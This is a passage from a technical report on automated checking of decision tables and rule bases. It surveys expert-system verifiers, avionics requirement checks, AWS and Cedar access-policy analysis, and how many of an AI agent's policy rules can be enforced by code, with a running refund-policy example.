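By about 1990, three other checkers, KB-Reducer (AT&T), EVA (Lockheed) and COVER (Concordia University, Montreal), could follow chains in which one rule's conclusion satisfies another rule's condition. Preece and colleagues compare their capabilities with those of the two early tools.

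| Checker | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Missing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ONCOCIN checker | between two rules | between two rules | no | yes, within each table |
| CHECK | between two rules | between two rules with identical conditions | yes | unmentioned values only |
| KB-Reducer | along chains | along chains | yes | no |
| EVA | along chains | along chains | yes | unmentioned values only |
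| COVER | along chains | along chains | yes | yes, with shortcuts |

COVER keeps the search for missing rules manageable by trying only combinations of inputs that existing rules relate to one another, starting with the smallest. If it finds that no rule covers customers with a pending identity check, it doesn't go on to list those customers with each possible amount and fraud status. On a base of 144 rules with 49 inputs of three values each, COVER examined about 11,000 combinations, whereas a full list would have had about 2.4 × 10²³. However, COVER may overlook a missing rule that needs two inputs if the existing rules never connect them.

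### What COVER found in working systems

In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994), Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five expert systems built for real applications, three in everyday use and two for demonstration. The developers had tested all five to their satisfaction and delivered them to users, so ordinary testing had missed any errors that COVER found.

Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, later summarised the anomalies in four of the systems. The sizes count rules or their equivalents.

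| System | Purpose | Size | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Missing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMU FDIR | diagnosing faults in NASA equipment | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAPES | recommending adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN | planning care for the UK health service | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | diagnosing faults at Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

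That makes 118 anomalies in total. A system's size does not reliably predict how many it has. DISPLAN had about 16 anomalies per 100 rules, while DMS1, the largest system, had fewer than two. Only DISPLAN extensively used general rules with variables, such as a rule about "any assessment category", and Preece and Shinghal think such rules give rule writers more chances to make subtle mistakes. The rows of a simple decision table have no such variables, so a refund table may have a lower rate of anomalies than DISPLAN.

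These are counts of anomalies, but Preece and Shinghal found that these frequently corresponded to errors, which the developers then corrected. In the NASA system, for example, one rule looked like a working part of the diagnosis but could never apply, because it required a control to be off while a gyroscope was on, which was impossible. It should have required the control to be on.

A conflict in DISPLAN was harder to see. For homeless patients, one rule set "going home" to "no", while another set every home-assessment category, including "going home", to "irrelevant". Neither rule looks wrong on its own, and a person reading the second would have to remember that the categories included "going home" to notice the conflict.

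Three kinds of anomaly often turned out to be false alarms. One was subsumption that the author had intended. In DMS1, one rule listed the circuit cards technicians should replace if four warning lamps were lit, and a later rule gave different advice if three of the same lamps were lit. The software tried rules in order of appearance, so it always tried the more specific rule first, but COVER had no information about that order. Another was circular reasoning that the designers had included on purpose.

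The third kind was a "missing" rule for a case that needed no action or could not occur. COVER reported that DMS1 had no rule for when a technician had replaced a fuse that had not blown, but the system would never ask about replacing such a fuse. Preece's summary shows no missing rules for DMS1, so it apparently leaves out at least this false alarm.

Some of these false alarms would be real errors in an agent's policy. A diagnostic system can reasonably give no output when nothing needs repair. But a customer's refund request needs an answer, and with gates like those of Reddy and colleagues, the payment goes ahead when no rule applies. Impossible combinations would still cause false alarms unless the author told the checker about them.

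The fastest checks were the most useful. They only compare each rule's conditions and conclusions with lists of the values that users can supply and the values that other rules can produce or use. This finds conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses and inputs that no rule reads. Preece and Shinghal recommend these checks because they took little computing time and found relatively many anomalies, most of which were probably errors. In a refund policy, such a check would catch a row that tests for the status "verifed" when the company's records use "verified".

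According to Preece, Boeing had also found a variety of faults by 1994, after using KB-Reducer to analyse seven of its expert systems.

### How many errors checkers miss

COVER's results don't show how many errors it missed, because nobody had a full list of the errors in those systems. Other researchers planted known faults in rule bases and counted how many each method found. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* reviews three such experiments.

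In the first study, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai at the University of Minnesota planted specification, design and programming faults in a 41-rule system about computer-chip manufacturing. A basic checker that compared pairs of rules found 38% of the specification faults, 27% of the design faults and 19% of the programming faults. Test cases written from the system's required functions found 75%, 92% and 62%. The comparison favors testing because this system was small enough to test exhaustively, which large systems rarely are. The refund table is also small enough, but someone would have to know the right outcome for every configuration.

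Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, at the contractor SAIC, planted faults in two systems for the nuclear power industry and asked developers and industry experts to find them. Groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as groups who only read the rules, took 18% less time and made half as many false identifications. This is good evidence that a checker helps human reviewers, but the groups that used VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, still found only 59% of the faults.

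The third experiment used a real system of 207 rules for diagnosing aerospace faults. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet made three faulty copies and ran three tools on each. In every copy, a checker for redundancy and conflict found at least 35% of the faults, while a checker for missing rules and a tool that generated test cases each found at least 27%. Together the tools found at least 61% in every copy, and fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. Three copies of one system are too few for precise estimates, but the small overlap suggests that a company would miss many faults if it relied on either checks or tests alone.

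These figures are low partly because rules can be complete and consistent and still give a wrong outcome, such as a dose of 250 milligrams instead of 25. A test case with a known correct dose would reveal the mistake.

### Preventing gaps and overlaps in business tables

Expert-system developers usually wrote rules first and checked them afterwards. Vanthienen's Prologa, a table editor from the Belgian university KU Leuven, reverses the order. The author first lists the inputs and divides each into values or ranges that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Prologa then generates a column for every combination, takes the outcomes from the author's statements of the policy, and merges neighbouring columns with the same outcome to shorten the table.

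For the refund policy, the author might divide the amount into "$100 or less" and "over $100". Combined with two yes-or-no inputs, this gives eight columns. The author can't leave out the $100 request, because one of the ranges has to include it. Each case also belongs to exactly one column, so columns can't overlap.

Suppose the author now enters two statements: refuse unverified customers, and escalate flagged accounts. Both apply to the two columns for unverified customers with flagged accounts, one for each range of amounts. Each of these columns therefore shows two contradictory outcomes, and the author has to choose one. A case the author forgot appears as a column with no outcome. If the author chooses escalation for the two contradictory columns and fills in the empty columns, merging reduces the eight columns to four, which match the four rows of the repaired refund table.

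With this method, ten yes-or-no inputs produce 1,024 columns before merging, so an author with many inputs has to divide the policy among several tables. Like a completeness check, the method can't detect a wrong outcome or a missing input.

DMN editors generally let authors type rows directly and then analyse the resulting table. Like the ONCOCIN checker, they look for gaps and overlaps within a table. They differ mainly in which tables they check and how they report the results. Checking tables one at a time can't find errors that arise only when one table feeds another, as in the refuelling example. COVER and KB-Reducer looked for such errors in expert systems more than thirty years ago.

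There are few published counts of defects in the decision tables that insurers, banks and other companies use. Data on defects in expert systems were also scarce, which Preece attributes partly to developers' reluctance to advertise failures. A company has even less reason to publish the errors in its refund or underwriting rules. The COVER results are therefore some of the best available evidence about real rule bases, but they come from a few systems built more than thirty years ago, so we can't use them to estimate an error rate for business tables today.

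### Adding rules over the years

Several examples in these studies show how a reasonable change can damage rules that worked before, but none of the studies followed a rule base for years and counted the errors each change introduced.

DISPLAN originally had a rule that lucid patients had no problem with their mental state. The developers later introduced the idea of an "irrelevant" assessment, adding one rule that made the mental-state assessment irrelevant for lucid patients and another that prevented an irrelevant category from being a problem. Together, the new rules made the old one redundant, but the developers left it in place. If someone later changed how DISPLAN handled irrelevant assessments, the old rule would still give the old answer for lucid patients.

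Duplicates carry the same risk, as Suwa and colleagues pointed out. Suppose a refund table contains two copies of the row that approves requests of $100 or less. The company lowers the limit to $50, and an editor updates the escalation row but only one of the copies. The other copy still approves an $80 refund, while the escalation row sends it to staff. The duplicate was harmless until this edit. A checker would report the new conflict in a table with the "unique" policy, but under "first" the agent might keep approving the refund without any warning.

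Rules that depend on their order are also fragile. DMS1 gave correct advice about the warning lamps only while the rule for four lamps stayed above the rule for three. Preece and Shinghal suggested adding a condition to the three-lamp rule that the fourth lamp must be off, so that the order would no longer matter. The developers kept the original rules because the extra conditions would have made them more complex. Anyone who rearranged the rules later would have to know about this unwritten dependency.

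These problems are a reason to run the checker after every edit. Computing time once made this difficult. KB-Reducer needed ten hours of processor time to check 570 rules, and its developers at Boeing wanted a version that would recheck only what had changed. The ONCOCIN checker could already check only the rules affected by recent edits. Computing time is no longer an obstacle for a small refund table.

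False alarms then become the larger problem, because the same harmless anomalies reappear after every edit and reviewers may start to ignore the whole list. Recording why someone accepted an anomaly, as Suwa and colleagues proposed, lets the checker hide it next time. But those reasons can go out of date. If the company changes the order of its fraud and identity checks, for example, the checker may keep hiding a conflict that has become real.

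## Defects found in avionics requirements and access-control policies

An error in flight software can endanger an aircraft, and one in a cloud access policy can expose private files to anyone on the internet. Engineers in both fields have checked specifications in real use for gaps and conflicts, and some have published the results.

### The A-7 flight program

The US Navy's A-7 attack aircraft ran a flight program of more than 16,000 lines of assembly code. The program's requirements document used tables in the Software Cost Reduction (SCR) notation. A condition table gives an output's value for each combination of system mode and condition, much like a decision table. A mode transition table lists the events that move the system from one mode to another, such as from one method of navigation to another.

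A team of computer scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory and a team of the engineers who maintained the flight program carefully reviewed a revised version of the document before its publication. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw then ran a checker on the tables (*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, 1996).

| Tables | Rows | Checked for | Reports | Real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
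| 36 condition tables | 98 | gaps and overlaps | 19 | 17, all gaps |
| 3 mode transition tables | 700 | overlaps | 57 | probably all but a few |

The whole analysis took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time.

Sixteen of the 17 gaps arose because a table omitted a possible value of an input. In nine of these, the missing value was the third setting of a variable called Slewing. Three others arose because a revision added a fourth steering phase to the three in an early document, but nobody updated the tables. Adding a "pending" identity status would create the same kind of gap in the refund table.

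The reviewers left gaps but no overlaps in the condition tables. Heitmeyer and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that a reader can spot an overlap from the rows on the page but can spot a gap only by also knowing every value the input can take. The document listed those values elsewhere or, for several inputs, not at all.

The mode transition tables were much longer, and the reviewers did miss overlaps in them. One of the three tables ran to more than 14 pages, and the checker had to compare 4,319 pairs of events. In one overlap it found, the requirements allowed the system to switch to either of two navigation modes if, under certain settings, Doppler navigation had just become available while the aircraft was between 70 and 80 degrees of latitude. Of the 57 overlaps, 54 were in the table for weapons modes. Many of those were already in the prose documents on which the engineers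 had based the table, but putting the requirements in a table made them searchable.

Both false alarms in the condition tables involved values that stood for combined settings of two devices. The checker had no information about how the settings combined, so the researchers confirmed by hand that those rows were correct.

Checking such tables by hand is expensive. Reviewers did this for the shutdown system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant, as part of a certification that cost over $40 million. Heitmeyer and colleagues cite the computer scientist David Parnas, who observed that these simple checks distracted the reviewers from harder safety questions.

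### Real and false conflicts in TCAS II

TCAS II is a collision-avoidance system that the United States requires on commercial aircraft with 30 or more passengers. Its requirements fill a little over 400 pages and describe the system as a set of states, with tables of conditions for moving between them. For example, the system can class a nearby aircraft as "proximate traffic", "potential threat" or "threat". If the same circumstances allow two different moves, the requirements contain a conflict.

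Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson published a completeness and consistency analysis for such requirements in 1996. They applied it to large parts of the TCAS II document and found errors that an extensive manual review had missed. One error involved the sensitivity level, a setting that affects how early the system warns pilots. The same conditions allowed a move from level 4 to either level 2 or level 5. According to the slides *Deterministic transitions*, a separate team using a different method found the same conflict in that early version of the requirements, so a fault in the checker is unlikely to explain it.

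The analysis also produced false alarms, sometimes in large numbers. In *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*, Czerny and Heimdahl (1998) checked two transitions out of the "proximate traffic" state. One downgrades an aircraft that is no longer close, and the other declares an aircraft a threat, which leads to evasive action. The checker reported more than four million potential conflicts between the two transitions.

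All of these reports disappeared when the researchers added a fact linking two parts of the requirements. Both parts recorded whether the other aircraft was reporting its altitude: one was a true-or-false variable, and the other was a state that could be "yes", "lost" or "no". When the variable is true, the state must be "yes". The checker had treated the two as independent, so it checked impossible cases, such as an aircraft that was reporting its altitude while the state was "lost". The same fact let the theorem prover PVS, a slower but more capable program, prove in 45 seconds that the two moves never conflict. Without it, PVS had run for over a day and not finished.

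The fast checker was prone to such false alarms because it treated every condition as a separate yes-or-no question. For instance, it could not detect that "x − y is over 1,200" and "x is at most 1,200 + y" cannot both be true. A refund policy would have the same problem if its author entered "over $100" and "$100 or less" as two unrelated yes-or-no inputs. Entering the amount as a number removes these false alarms, but a person still has to supply any fact that links two separate inputs.

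Czerny and Heimdahl also analysed 14 pairs of moves out of two other states. Five pairs proved consistent within seconds. For each of the other nine, the fast checker reported between 4 and 403 conflicts, and PVS reduced these to between 1 and 46. The remaining conflicts still looked real when the researchers inspected them by hand. But the people who maintained the requirements explained that a move out of a higher-level state takes precedence over a move out of a state inside it, so none of the nine pairs conflicted.

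Such a precedence rule works like a hit policy, so it can also hide a mistake.

Czerny and Heimdahl recommend inspecting a checker's reports individually if there are few of them, say 30 or fewer. If there are thousands, the analyst should look for a missing fact first, because people trying to write consistent requirements are unlikely to have made thousands of separate mistakes.

### Impossible cases in autopilot tables

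The same problem arose in work on autopilots at about the same time. In *TBell*, Hoover and Chen (1994) describe a decision-table checker, later renamed TableWise, that they built for NASA in cooperation with Honeywell. One example table determines, among other things, when the autopilot should climb. It has 15 inputs. The phase of flight has five possible values, a comparison of altitudes has three, and the other 13 inputs have two each, which makes 5 × 3 × 2¹³ = 122,880 configurations.

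Hoover and Chen found that the tables usually had few overlaps but often left many cases uncovered, the same pattern as in the A-7's condition tables. They report this as general experience, not as a count of errors.

A smaller table, which selects a target speed during descent, shows why the gaps were hard to interpret. Its six inputs give 96 configurations. Checking each one against the table's conditions shows that 14 match no row and four match two rows with different outcomes. Hoover and Chen had altered the table for their demonstration, so these numbers don't measure the quality of Honeywell's design.

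Twelve of the 14 gaps are cases in which the aircraft has no descent path and isn't constructing one. The other two occur because the rows cover only two of the speed mode's three values. All four conflicts are cases in which the aircraft has a descent path and is also constructing one. If those two conditions can never hold together, the conflicts are false alarms. If a descending aircraft always has a path or is constructing one, the twelve gaps are false alarms too. Honeywell's engineers considered many combinations impossible, but Hoover and Chen found that nobody had clearly documented which ones.

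They proposed listing those combinations in the table under an extra outcome, "Illegal". Hoover, Guaspari and Humenn (1996), in *Applications of Formal Methods to Specification and Safety of Avionics Software*, developed this into preconditions, which let an author record which cases can never occur so the checker skips them. A precondition has the same effect as the missing fact about TCAS II, and a reviewer can see and challenge it.

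Hoover and colleagues also introduced assertion tables, which describe when an outcome must or must not occur. For the refund table, an author might assert that the agent never approves a refund for an unverified customer. A table with "approve" and "refuse" swapped would pass the completeness and consistency check but violate this assertion. Tests of this kind became the main use of automated checking in cloud access control.

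### Turning an access policy into a formula

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) write policies that determine who can read or change their data. Each statement in a policy allows or denies certain actions on certain resources by certain users. AWS denies a request unless some statement allows it, and a statement that denies it overrides any that allow it. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the conditions of the "allow" statements, and D₁, D₂ and so on are those of the "deny" statements, then the policy permits a request x exactly when:

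> (A₁(x) or A₂(x) or …) and not (D₁(x) or D₂(x) or …)

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, an Amazon tool that turns a policy into this formula and passes it to SMT solvers. The paper illustrates the tool with two policies for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers.

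Zelkova can test whether Y permits everything that X permits by asking a solver for a request that X allows but Y doesn't. No such request exists, so Y is at least as permissive as X. The reverse test does find a request, because Y lets someone who is neither a student nor a teaching assistant read the answers. Each of Y's statements looks reasonable separately, and together they determine the outcome of every request, but "everyone" mistakenly includes strangers.

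A security rule can take the place of one of the policies. Suppose the university wants people to read course files only from its own network. An administrator writes a second policy that permits everything except reading from elsewhere, and Zelkova looks for a request that satisfies:

> policy(x) and not limit(x)

If the solver proves that no such request exists, the limit holds under the course policy for every possible request, including untested ones. For the repaired refund table, the equivalent query searches for a case that the table approves even though the customer is unverified. The solver would find none, because only row 1 approves anything and it requires verification.

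Policies can contain wildcards, such as "any file whose name begins with Exam", which make them very hard to analyze in the worst case. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen queries within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. If they take too long, it returns "unknown", and the calling software must handle that result. Amazon's storage service then treats the policy as public, which protects the data but can lock out legitimate users.

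In 2018, Amazon ran Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, and its solver queries later reached a billion a day. *Block Public Access* (2020) describes a related check within the storage service that analyses millions of policies daily for unintended public access. The check usually avoids the solver by considering only the part of a policy that applies to untrusted users. Such checks therefore take little enough computation for routine use, but these figures don't measure how many faulty policies they caught.

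### Permit and forbid rules in Cedar

Amazon later released Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Developers keep the rules outside the application's code, and a separate engine decides each request. *Cedar* (2024) explains that its designers limited what the language can express so that a solver could analyse every policy precisely. Part of the original refund policy might look like this:

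```
permit (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.amount < 100 && context.verified };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.flagged };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the context contains the facts that come with it. Like AWS access policies, Cedar denies a request that matches no "permit" rule, and any matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit". A $50 refund on a flagged account matches both the "permit" and the "forbid" rule, so Cedar denies it. A $100 request on an unflagged account matches neither, so Cedar denies that too. Every request gets exactly one answer, regardless of the order of the rules.

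This removes ambiguity when the agent is running, but it doesn't correct the rules. The default denial acts like an "otherwise: refuse" row, so it hides the gap at $100 in the original refund table. If an editor types 1000 instead of 100, Cedar will consistently permit refunds of up to $999 to verified customers without a flag.

A "forbid" rule can also disable a later "permit". Suppose the fraud team adds a rule permitting refunds on flagged accounts that it has investigated and cleared. The old "forbid" still matches those accounts, so the new rule never takes effect, like a masked row in a table that uses the "first" hit policy. A solver can find this mistake by checking whether any request matches the new "permit" and no "forbid". If none does, the new rule has no effect.

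Missing data can have the opposite effect. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. If a request arrived without the "flagged" field, the "forbid" rule above would cause an error and be ignored, and a verified customer could receive a $50 refund on an account that should have been blocked. Cedar's validator can catch such mistakes in advance by checking rules against declared types, but developers have to declare the types and run the validator.

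Cedar can also only return allow or deny, not "escalate". A developer could define a second action, such as asking staff to approve a refund, with its own rules. The agent would then refuse only if the rules permitted neither action. A checker would have to examine both sets of rules together to look for missing cases.

To analyze Cedar rules, a program translates them into the input language of SMT solvers. *How We Built Cedar* describes this translation as sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that if the solver finds no request that breaks a property, none exists. Completeness means that if the solver does report one, the rules really would produce that result, unlike in many of the TCAS II reports. Decidability means that a program can in principle compute the answer to every question. The solver may still report a request that never occurs in practice if nobody has included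 the facts that rule it out.

An editor can use the solver to confirm that a rewritten set of rules grants the same permissions as the old one. If the editor changed "< 100" to "<= 100" in the refund rule, the solver would find that a $100 request now gets a different answer. The editor could then confirm that this was the only intended change.

Amazon has also verified the software that applies access rules. In a conference keynote, Rungta (2024) described how AWS ran more than a quadrillion tests before replacing its authorization engine, which evaluates policies trillions of times a day, with a formally verified one. Such a proof shows that the engine follows its specification, but a customer's rules can still be wrong.

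### Checking agents' tool calls

Amazon extended this approach to AI agents in December 2025, when it introduced Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. A gateway checks each of an agent's tool calls against Cedar rules before forwarding it. In these rules, the tool is the action and the call's arguments are part of the context. Unlike the gates of Reddy and colleagues, this gate blocks any call that no rule permits.

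Developers can write the rules themselves or have a language model draft them from plain-language instructions. Amazon says automated reasoning then identifies rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. For example, a rule that permits every call to the refund tool is too permissive, and one that requires an amount both under $50 and over $100 is impossible to satisfy.

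These proofs about the rules hold for all requests of the declared types, but they don't establish that the rules match the company's written policy, that the facts in a request are true, or that the agent handles a blocked call sensibly. The mistyped $1,000 limit permits some refunds and blocks others, so a search for rules that permit everything or nothing wouldn't detect it. A solver could detect it if somebody supplied the assertion that the agent may never refund $100 or more without approval. The gateway also can't control actions that an agent takes by another route.

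### Conditions for a useful check

The successful checks in aviation and cloud computing depended on the inputs having declared types. The A-7 reviewers missed gaps largely because the document didn't consistently list the possible values. An agent's policy only partly meets this condition. Tool arguments and database fields usually have types, and the airline policy in τ²-bench names its three cabins and three membership levels. But customers explain their reasons for cancelling in conversation, and a person or program has to convert each explanation into one of a fixed set of values before a rule can use it.

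The specifications also had a fairly stable vocabulary. Each AWS service publishes a list of the actions that policies can mention, so "read this file" has the same meaning in every policy. The vocabulary of the A-7 requirements did change with the fourth steering phase, and three errors followed. An agent's tools provide a similar list of actions, and their names probably change less often than the wording of a prompt. But prose policies use terms that may not match any stored field, such as whether insurance "covers" a customer's reason, and two editors may define those terms differently.

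Someone has to be able to decide whether each of the checker's findings is a real problem. The maintainers of TCAS II recognised that nine pairs of apparent conflicts were harmless, and Honeywell's engineers had opinions about which flight conditions were impossible. Amazon found that most cloud customers would not write specifications, so it built a service that lists who outside an account can access its data. The customer only has to decide whether each finding is acceptable. A company could review an AI agent's permissions in the same way, but if customer-service managers wrote the refund policy and engineers wrote the tools, the company would have to choose which group decides how the agent should handle a $100 refund request.

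## How much of an agent's policy can be written as a table

A company can put a rule in a decision table only if somebody can say which facts the rule depends on and what should happen in each case. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many agent rules meet this condition. They reviewed agent safety benchmarks, then sorted the rules of three benchmarks by whether ordinary code could enforce them.

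### Benchmarks without checkable rules

The team searched a large preprint server for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 that proposed safety or security tests for tool-calling agents, and found 413 candidates. A small language model screened the titles and abstracts and removed 112 that didn't propose a benchmark. Its labels agreed closely with a researcher's on a sample of 100. The team inspected the other 301 by hand, kept 80, and classified them by how precisely the designers told the agent what to do.

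| Instructions to the agent | General-purpose agents | Specialised agents | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no safety rules | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| general goals only | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| verifiable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| verifiable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Of the 80 benchmarks, 68 (85%) have no rules or only general goals. A rule is verifiable if someone could prove from a record of the agent's actions that the agent complied with it. "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" is not verifiable, because nobody has defined "unsafe". In another benchmark, AgentHarm, agents are supposed to refuse to help forge a passport, but they are never instructed to put safety before the user's request.

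Unwritten rules can also contradict one another without anyone noticing. In one task in CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for sales and customer-service agents, saying whether a sales lead is qualified counts as a privacy violation, but another task requires an answer to an almost identical question. Hong and colleagues had planned to reconstruct the rules behind such benchmarks, but dropped the plan because these conflicts were so common. In a decision table, the two tasks would probably be a single configuration with two outcomes, which a checker would report.

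The 85% figure measures what researchers test and is weak evidence about the policies companies write. All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the whole agent involve specialised agents, such as an airline's customer-service agent. These agents have a narrow job and few tools, so somebody can list the rules in advance. The refund agent is a favourable case for the same reason.

### Rules that code can enforce

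For the second study, the team chose τ²-bench and CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars. They wanted a third field, but the only other benchmarks with verifiable rules for the whole agent were also about customer service. They therefore used MedAgentBench, which tests assistants for electronic medical records. It has no safety policy, so they had language models write one. One model produced 50 rules from a description of the assistant's job and tools. An automated hazard analysis, which works from possible harms to the rules that would prevent them, produced 5,138 more candidates. The team sampled, merged and split these to get 38 additional rules, for a total of 88.

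Each sentence in the two human-written policies counted as a candidate requirement, giving 120 for τ²-bench and 18 for CAR-bench. The researchers set aside sentences that only gave information, such as what a customer's profile contains, and requirements that an agent's behaviour could not fulfil. They also removed medical rules that the model had invented without regard to the available tools. For each remaining requirement, they asked whether any of six kinds of check could enforce it.

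Four of the checks are simple. API validation compares a tool call with stored data before the tool runs, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer. A schema constraint rejects output that isn't a well-formed tool call or message. With user confirmation, code asks the customer for a "yes" instead of relying on the model to ask. A response template replaces the model's own wording with fixed text. The other two take more work. Temporal logic controls the order of tool calls, and information-flow control tracks where data came from and where it may go.

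| Policy | Author | Requirements | Enforceable by code | By API validation alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench | people | 51 | 42 (82%) | 34 |
| CAR-bench | people | 18 | 17 (94%) | 11 |
| MedAgentBench | language models | 57 | 34 (60%) | 16 |
| Total | | 126 | 93 (74%) | 61 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages that Hong and colleagues report. Simple checks are enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, or 95%. The other five are all in the medical policy.

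API validation is the check most like a row of a decision table. It covers just under half of all the requirements, and two-thirds of those in τ²-bench. The share that would fit in a table is probably somewhat higher, because an author can turn some of the other checks into inputs. For example, code can record that the customer has confirmed or that their identity is verified, and a row can test either fact. A response template doesn't belong in a table that chooses between approving, escalating and refusing, because it controls the wording of a message.

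The medical policy, which a model wrote, lowers the average. Code can enforce 59 of the 69 requirements that people wrote, or 86%. The researchers asked the model for verifiable rules without mentioning enforcement, to avoid favouring either result, but a hospital might write quite different rules. Ten of the medical requirements need expert knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug, so the team classified them as enforceable without building the checks. If we count only checks that the team built or that the benchmark already had, the total falls from 93 to 83, or 66%.

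Hong and colleagues consider 74% a lower bound, since other engineers might find ways to enforce more. But the percentages are based on the number of sentences, so a rule about tone counts as much as a limit on refunds.

### Rules that resist code

Code could not enforce the remaining 33 requirements, 23 of them in the medical policy. The researchers found four recurring kinds.

Some requirements are about style. For example, a medical assistant may have to stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgments. No stored field records whether a sentence is neutral, so a table has no input to test.

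Other rules forbid fabrication. The agent in τ²-bench may give customers only information that came from the customer or the tools. Code can compare a price in a message with the price in the database, but false promises are harder to catch because a model can phrase them in so many ways. A response template removes this risk only for messages a company can write in advance, such as a cancellation summary.

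Procedural rules prescribe the order of a conversation. For example, an airline's agent should ask for the customer's details before the trip details when booking a flight. Code that enforces the order of tool calls can't enforce this rule, because the agent asks these questions in ordinary messages. A developer could give the two stages to separate agents and start the second only when the first has finished, though this means redesigning the system. If the company cares more about having the details than about their order, a gate can block the booking until the agent has collected them all.

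The last kind requires common sense. The airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing this with a rule that code can enforce, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's response exactly matches the word "compensation". The invented messages below compare that rule with a looser version that looks for the word anywhere in the message.

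| Customer's message | Explicit request? | Exact match | Word anywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation | yes | allow | allow |
| I want compensation for the delay | yes | block | allow |
| Pay my hotel bill, since you cancelled my flight | yes | block | block |
| I don't want compensation, just another flight | no | block | allow |

The exact match never lets the agent pay someone who hasn't asked, but it blocks two of the three real requests. The looser match accepts one of those two, but also lets the agent pay a customer who has just declined. Adding "pay", "refund" and "reimburse" to the list would catch more requests and cause more false matches.

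The original rule also forbids the offer, which is a message, while both versions block the payment instead. An agent could still offer a voucher unprompted, and the customer would only have to reply with the right word for the payment to go through. The exact match would work better if the company's website had a "request compensation" button, because the request would then be a recorded fact.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the general problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to a car, but it's unclear whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty about what a general word covers "open texture". He argued that rule-makers can't remove it in advance, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. They can fix a word's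 meaning for all future cases, but then they decide those cases before knowing what they involve, as happens with the trigger word and the customer with the hotel bill.

A completeness check doesn't remove open texture either. If a table has the yes-or-no input "customer asked for compensation", a checker can prove that the rows cover both values, but it can't determine which one applies to the request about the hotel.

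### Refusals based on facts and refusals based on meaning

Refusals include some of the easiest and some of the hardest rules to put in a table. One of the easiest is the rule against cancelling a trip the customer has partly flown. Under an older version of the airline policy, the agent "cannot help" in this case, while under the version in τ²-bench, it sends the customer to a human. With either version, code can look up the flight's status and block the cancellation, whatever the customer says.

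The rest of the airline's cancellation rule also depends on recorded facts, except for the customer's reason for cancelling. If an insured customer writes that a parent is ill, someone has to decide whether the insurance covers that. A model could classify the reason and pass the result to the table, but the table's answer would be only as reliable as the classification.

Other refusals depend entirely on what someone intends. Suppose someone asks the refund agent which documents staff accept as proof of identity. A genuine customer may ask this to have the right papers ready, and an impostor may send the same sentence to learn what to forge. No field in the database distinguishes them. The agent can also answer without calling a tool, so a gate on tool calls never runs.

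The company could base the rule on a fact instead of intent, for example by giving this information only to customers who have logged in. That rule fits in a table, but it would turn away genuine customers who had lost their passwords and help an impostor who had stolen one. As with the trigger word, the company would be accepting known errors to get a rule it can check.

### Judgment and fixed limits in AI developers' rules

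AI developers face the same choice on a larger scale, because they write rules for models that other companies will use in ways the developers can't predict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The company revised it in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

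The revision organises the Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want.

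The missing $100 case in the original refund table shows the appeal of this approach. A model with good judgment would probably have noticed that the request fell between two rules and asked a member of staff.

The difficulty is knowing in advance what the model will do. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples as overdetermined, meaning that several considerations favour the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. Similarly, one example of a $5 refund request and another of a $900 request don't show where the refund limit is.

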